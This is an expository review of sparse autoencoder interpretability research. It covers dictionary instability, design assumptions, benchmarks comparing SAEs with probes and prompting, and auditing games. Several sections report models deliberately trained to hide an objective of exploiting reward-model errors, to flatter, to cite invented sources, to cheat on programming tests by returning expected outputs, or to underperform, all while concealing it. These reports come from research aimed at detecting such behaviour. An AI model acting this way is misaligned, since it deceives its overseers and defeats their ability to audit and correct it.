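"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2, from 768 to 98,304 features, by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction of GPT-2's activations improved, the feature carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the feature mostly duplicated something already there. Cosine similarity served as a quick substitute for testing every combination. By that measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest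 dictionary had no close match in the smallest, so the smallest was incomplete. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure".

Larger dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can describe a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, so it needs one active feature. Training favours the larger dictionary because its description is sparser, even if the network itself represents colour and shape separately.

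To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder represented each direction as a sum of about four more general ones. For example, an "Einstein" feature broke down into parts related to scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

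This is good evidence that many entries are at least partly combinations. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may also contain something specific to Einstein. It also favours sparse descriptions, so its parts need not be the network's basic units either. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one to suit the task. They studied only GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, but similar splitting occurs in very large dictionaries, including one for Claude 3 Sonnet that has eleven San Francisco features.

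### What each design can find

An autoencoder may miss some concepts because its design cannot represent them well, whatever its size or seed. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out what common designs assume about the activations.

In a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose that along some direction the activations are near 0 for cold objects, 1 for warm ones and 5 for hot ones. A feature that becomes active above 0.5 responds to both warm and hot objects, and no threshold would make it respond to warm objects alone. TopK features have more flexible boundaries, because only the largest few are active at once and so whether one is active depends on the others. But TopK uses the same number of active features for every input, even though some concepts need more dimensions than others.

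Hindupur and colleagues tested both limits on artificial data. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders had features that detected one concept with a perfect F1 score of 1, but none scored above 0.5 for a concept that no flat boundary could separate. In another test, five concepts needed between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK autoencoder explained 80% of a concept's variance only when its active features outnumbered the dimensions that concept needed.

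The group then built an alternative called SpaDE, which compares each activation with a set of learned reference points. Its features are strongest near their reference points, and the number of active features can vary:

z = sparsemax(−λ d(x, W)).

Here d(x, W) lists the squared distances from the activations x to the reference points W, and λ controls how strongly distance counts. Sparsemax turns the results into strengths that add up to 1, many of them zero. A reference point at 1 would let a feature respond to warm objects but not to hot ones.

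SpaDE scored 1 on both concepts in the first test, which is unsurprising because the group had designed it for such cases. It also had the most specific features for ten classes of photographs in DINOv2, which is better evidence that the problem occurs in real networks. But SpaDE also relies on the assumption that distance separates concepts, and it can split a concept into overly narrow pieces. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that no design is best for every network. Someone choosing a design therefore has to guess how the network arranges its concepts, which is part of what the dictionary was meant to reveal.

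### Does a useful dictionary have to be unique?

One reply to these results is to make dictionaries more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2:

| Design | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
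| HierarchicalTopK, trained for several sparsity levels at once | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The oldest design was the most stable but explained the least variance. The group avoided most of this trade-off by pooling features from several runs. They removed near-duplicates, selected the features most likely to reappear and briefly trained a new dictionary that started from them. This dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. The method needs more compute because it requires several training runs. Other researchers have improved stability by tying features to examples in the data or by training on text the model generated.

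But a feature can be stable across runs and still have a misleading label. This would happen if absorption made every run omit India from the "Asia" feature.

Another reply is that a description can be useful without being the only correct one. Anthropic called its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet an "approximate decomposition". Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, and doubt that it is a complete list of what the model uses. This defence is reasonable for many purposes. If a feature for errors in code reliably changes what a model writes, it doesn't matter much that another dictionary would split it into three. But it matters a great deal if the goal is an inventory of what the model uses, because the entries depend on the size of the dictionary and partly on the random seed.

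### Did researchers forget earlier work?

Some critics think the field learned these lessons late because researchers ignored what others had already done. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe two communities that studied similar questions in parallel. One grew out of natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. The other, which calls its work "mechanistic interpretability", produced most of the research on circuits and dictionaries. They argue that "mechanistic" is used in four ways: for research that makes causal claims, for any study of a model's internals, for one community, and for the whole field. They trace the confusion over the word to the divide between the two communities.

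According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), many NLP researchers complained that mechanistic interpretability researchers were "rediscovering" methods that NLP had already adopted and refined. The mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight. The NLP community, in turn, had formed mostly unaware of the mechanistic work on images. The boundary between the two groups' methods has since blurred. Probing, for example, is older than mechanistic interpretability, but many people now call it a mechanistic method. Barez and colleagues include probes and concept-based methods in their survey and say these may sometimes be enough without a mechanistic analysis.

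Casper made a similar charge of repeating or ignoring earlier work in the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of posts. *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024), a later post in the series, makes a different complaint. Casper had made ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on autoencoders, and found the paper "full of brilliant experiments" but short of expectations. Casper began to worry that "safety washing", or making a company look safe, explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. One reader replied that Anthropic could leave some robustness tests for later, and that independent researchers could run some of the missing experiments, though not the ones on large models. Researchers outside the company later ran both the random-network and repeat-training controls on open models.

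Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, gives a more favourable history, in which the field inherited most of its ideas from neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of how networks represent things. Looking for a neuron's strongest inputs goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work in 1959, and switching neurons off resembles cooling part of a brain. But researchers overlooked mixed selectivity, the long-established finding in neuroscience that one neuron can respond to several things. Sharkey thinks this oversight turned polysemantic neurons into a crisis for the early circuits work. In a comment below the post, Sharkey estimates that knowing the older literature would have saved some time, but not a huge amount. Sharkey was one of the first to try sparse autoencoders and co-authored the study by Leask and colleagues.

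The dictionary papers generally credit the sources of their method. Leask and colleagues cite Olshausen and Field's work on sparse coding, and Cunningham and colleagues list older work on sparse-coding algorithms. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) cites a 2015 paper on sparse word vectors. Hindupur and colleagues cite the TCAV paper and compare their conclusion with an older result about disentanglement, the attempt to separate independent factors in data.

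They credit earlier controls less consistently.

| Control | Before dictionaries | With dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Network Dissection, 2017 | Cunningham's group, 2023; Korznikov and colleagues, 2026 |
| Random network | Adebayo's group, 2018 | *Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023; Heap and colleagues, 2025 |
| Repeated training | TCAV, 2017 | Paulo and Belrose, 2025; Gerasimov and colleagues, 2026 |

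Heap and colleagues cite the saliency study by Adebayo's group as the template for their test. Korznikov and colleagues do not, although they also call their experiments "sanity checks". Neither they nor Gerasimov and colleagues cite Network Dissection or TCAV. These missing citations do not prove that anyone copied or overlooked the earlier work, since repeating an experiment with a new seed is ordinary practice.

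Saying that researchers forgot these controls therefore overstates the problem. Cunningham's group compared its features with random directions from the start, and Anthropic's first major dictionary paper included a random network. The larger problem was that researchers were too slow to repeat the tests when their methods changed. The random-network test had worked on a one-layer transformer, but Heap and colleagues did not publish their test on larger models until eight months after Anthropic published its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Early evidence of stability came from ReLU autoencoders, and OpenAI used the less stable TopK design for GPT-4 before Paulo and Belrose compared the two.

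## Known concepts and unknown ones: what lists and dictionaries are each good for

A dictionary whose entries change with the random seed is a poor inventory, but it may still be useful. How useful depends on whether the investigator already has a concept in mind. Someone who wants to detect text about basketball, or make a model write about the Golden Gate Bridge, has a concept and needs a direction for it. An investigator trying to find out why a model answers an English question in Russian doesn't yet know what concept to look for.

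Labelled examples should help with the first task. A linear probe trained on them can use any direction in the layer, whereas a classifier built on dictionary features can use only the information the dictionary preserves. Suppose a harmful request produces the activations (5, 2, 1) and a harmless one produces (5, 2, 0). A dictionary that ignores the third neuron gives both requests the same features, but a probe can use that neuron to distinguish them.

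Labels alone can't uncover unknown concepts, because someone has to decide what to label. But a dictionary isn't the only way to find them. OpenAI's researchers found high-low frequency detectors by looking at pictures. A dictionary therefore has to do better than labelled examples at finding known concepts and better than other methods at finding unknown ones.

### Steering and detecting 500 named concepts

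In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simpler methods on two Gemma 2 models. For each layer they tested, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for the SAE dictionaries. For each concept, they prepared 144 labelled training texts and about 72 test texts, some of which used a related word in a different sense.

They scored detection by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, each method tried to make the model include the concept while answering ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (*c*), relevance to the instruction (*r*) and fluency (*f*), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

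3 / (1/*c* + 1/*r* + 1/*f*).

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. Any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0, so an answer that ignores the concept scores 0 even if it is fluent and relevant.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
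| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Much of the SAEs' poor detection score came from using labels to choose features. When Wu and colleagues used the training texts to choose a feature instead, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the best methods. They acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. But counting words did about as well as the better-chosen features, so much of the detection task required no access to the model's activations.

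Choosing better detectors did not improve steering. The linear probe was also excellent at detecting concepts but worse than the SAEs at steering, so a direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer the model towards it well. The benchmark favoured the SAEs in one respect, because every concept came from a dictionary label, while an independent list would have included concepts with no dictionary entry.

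Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. When they used a supervised procedure to select and label features, the SAEs came close to LoRA's steering performance on the same benchmark. The dictionaries evidently contained better features than the original test had used. However, this method also needs supervision, and LoRA itself had scored well below prompting.

### Probing under difficult conditions

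In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions in which a dictionary might beat an ordinary probe. When data is scarce or unreliable, a probe can easily pick up accidental patterns, and a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features might pick up fewer.

They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each SAE probe, they trained a classifier on the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They then imitated a practitioner who tries several methods and applies the one that does best on validation data to new data, first choosing from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus SAE probes.

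With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage when the group cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class rare. They also showed no advantage when the group flipped up to half of the training labels and compared them directly with logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe.

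SAE probes also often did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. After translation into French the score fell to 0.64, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. The label "mentions of living rooms" was too broad. (The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet did respond in several languages, so this varies between features.)

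The choice of baseline had a large effect. These probes read activations only at the last token, but Anthropic researchers had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used the whole text. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found that using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text raised the share of tasks SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they gave the ordinary probes a way to learn which tokens mattered, the share fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers describe a pattern in which promising results misled them at first and the improvements disappeared when they worked hard on a baseline.

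### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on the safety problem of detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt. The training prompts included several jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. The test prompts used different jailbreaks and also included harmless requests that looked harmful.

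An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 even on the new prompts. No single dictionary feature could fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team then decided to give basic research on SAEs less priority, partly because of its own result. Other groups had also found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge from models. Absorption and other known defects remained, and the successful applications with clear baselines were mostly narrow. The team argued that if dictionaries were a big step forward, it should be easier to find tasks on which they outperform other methods. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to help with exploratory debugging,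 and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

Samuel Marks of Anthropic objected that such experiments do not test whether a dictionary describes a model well. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not beat an ordinary probe, because a classifier that depends on a few understandable concepts does not necessarily generalise better. He thought a fairer test would let a person inspect the features and exclude those irrelevant to the task.

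The objection is reasonable, and Smith and colleagues had themselves become less confident that an ideal dictionary would win. But the objection does not explain all of their results. They also trained an ordinary linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, without restricting the probe to a few features. On the new prompts, this probe scored up to 0.05 lower than a probe on the original activations, which suggests that the dictionary had discarded relevant information.

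### The argument for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that these failures do not count against the best use of dictionaries. Investigators supply the concept in probing and steering, but in the successful applications they are trying to discover it.

They call a concept "unknown" when nobody can say in advance that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. A researcher can know what surprise is without knowing that it affects how many people click on a headline. Finding such concepts is a more modest goal than finding features that people have no word for.

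Their main example is a method by Movva and others for finding out what predicts an outcome, such as readers' engagement with news headlines:

1. Turn each headline into a list of numbers with a language model, and train an SAE on these lists.
2. Select the dictionary features that best predict engagement.
3. Have a language model label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis of the form "headlines about X get more engagement".

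This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting short word sequences, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

A researcher can then check each hypothesis by marking which headlines contain the concept, without using the dictionary again, so a faulty feature can still be useful. For example, a "protest" feature that responds to only half of the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but it can still suggest protest as a concept to test. A person or a language model can then find the headlines it missed.

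The support for this argument is not independent, because Movva is an author of both papers. The result is also about headlines, not the model that processed them. And if no dictionary entry suggests a hypothesis, checking the others cannot reveal it.

Other applications do concern models. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison of two versions of the open model OLMo 2, which used dictionary features to find that the larger one handled archaic spellings better. They also cite case studies by Lindsey and colleagues, in which a "rabbit" feature became active before Claude 3.5 Haiku began the line of verse ending in that word.

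### A model with a hidden objective

A fair test of discovery needs a secret that the organisers know and the investigators don't. Marks and others ran such a test, an auditing game, in 2025. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. According to these documents, reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, share 52 odd preferences, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the target model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

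*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams of investigators discovered the underlying objective, which was to exploit the reward models' supposed errors.

This does not show how much the dictionary contributed. Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning, was a good baseline in the game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues summarise a rerun with AI agents as investigators. The agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the invented documents, but failed with one whose data did not. The dictionary may therefore have worked partly as an elaborate way to search the training data.

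Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their own version with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. They compared an SAE with a natural language autoencoder, a method that needs no dictionary. One language model writes a description *z* of an activation *h*, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the error

|h − ĥ(z)|²,

where ĥ(z) is the rebuilt activation. The description can use any words, so it is not limited to a fixed set of entries.

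The group trained both tools on general text that did not mention the fictional study. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could identify the hidden objective even when they had no training data to search. The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the test. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but the agents did not find one for reward-model bias. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

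The comparison favoured the descriptions because the model that wrote them started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held information about the fictional study. The group had also chosen a layer where earlier work had located the relevant concept, and descriptions from a later layer did not mention reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no earlier work to help them choose a layer. The descriptions also often contain false details, so the group looks for themes that recur over several tokens.

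### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Because one game with one secret is little evidence, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, invented citations and a bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in four ways and trained all 56 resulting models not to confess.

The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

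With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them looked inside the model. Each used a second language model to write many varied prompts. The target then continued raw text, wrote the user's next message or completed an answer that the tool had started. SAEs helped little on any type of target.

SAEs did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one version, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with an SAE. It used the SAE's features for regulation and criticism of government to decide what to ask. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that only use prompts, and in 14 with another method that doesn't use a dictionary. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes that method, which uses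 a model trained to answer questions about activations.

The agent was partly responsible for the failures. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the same features.

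The result may also not apply to every hidden behaviour. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Prompting can reveal a behaviour only if some prompt brings it out. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game, in which investigators without access to the models' internals could not identify models that deliberately underperformed.

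### Uses in published model assessments

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had tried SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles as tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It also trained an SAE on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model it described in April. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, lists features labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

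Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two cases from the Opus 4.6 assessment in which a natural language autoencoder gave researchers their first hypothesis. In one, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. It still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" in the message to "champagne". The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

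In the other, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with features for numbers ending in 91 already active on the original problem. Here the researchers used dictionary features to check a hypothesis that another method had produced.

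These cases show that the tools can be useful in practice, but we can't tell from them which one helps researchers discover the most, because the published examples are selected and nobody ran the alternatives on the same problems.

### Whether cheaper methods discover as much

The best argument for dictionaries is that they can reveal patterns nobody thought to look for. While preparing their data on harmful intent, Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. It turned out that only the harmless prompts included questions. The team were not sure they would have noticed this with linear probes alone.

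Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. One feature distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's mainly by punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts in the collection ended in a full stop more often. Another responded to ungrammatical sentences and often did not match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from the dataset's label for 25% of them.

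But the group could make both discoveries without a dictionary. It ran an ordinary probe for ChatGPT's writing over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and the probe responded most strongly to punctuation. Training the probe required labels for who wrote each text but none for full stops. An ordinary probe also picked out mislabelled sentences in the grammar dataset. Both methods take much less compute than training a dictionary, though this matters less if many people can reuse the dictionary.

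This reply is weaker because the researchers found the problems with SAE features first and tried the probes afterwards, when they knew what to look for. A better test would give the two methods to separate teams that did not know about the problems in advance.

The results for known concepts are weak evidence about discovery, because the investigators already knew which concepts they were looking for. The headline study and the audits test discovery more directly, but their results conflict. One possible reason is that every headline came with a measure of engagement, which made it easy to pick the relevant features out of thousands. An auditor usually has no such measure. The agent in the study by Sheshadri and colleagues received up to 50 features for each token and had to guess which ones mattered. If this explanation is right, dictionaries will be most useful for discovery when there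 is a measured outcome to explain.

Marks thinks the division into known and unknown concepts leaves out the most important case, where people can name a concept but have no data that isolates it. For example, a model might give the answers it represents as correct, or the answers people already believe. When people are right, these answers are the same, so labelled examples of them cannot show which the model is giving. A dictionary might have a separate feature for each behaviour. Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems, and most of the rest to cases like this one.

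There is still little evidence for this use. Marks and others used dictionary features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any labelled data that isolated gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later proved an effective alternative. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.
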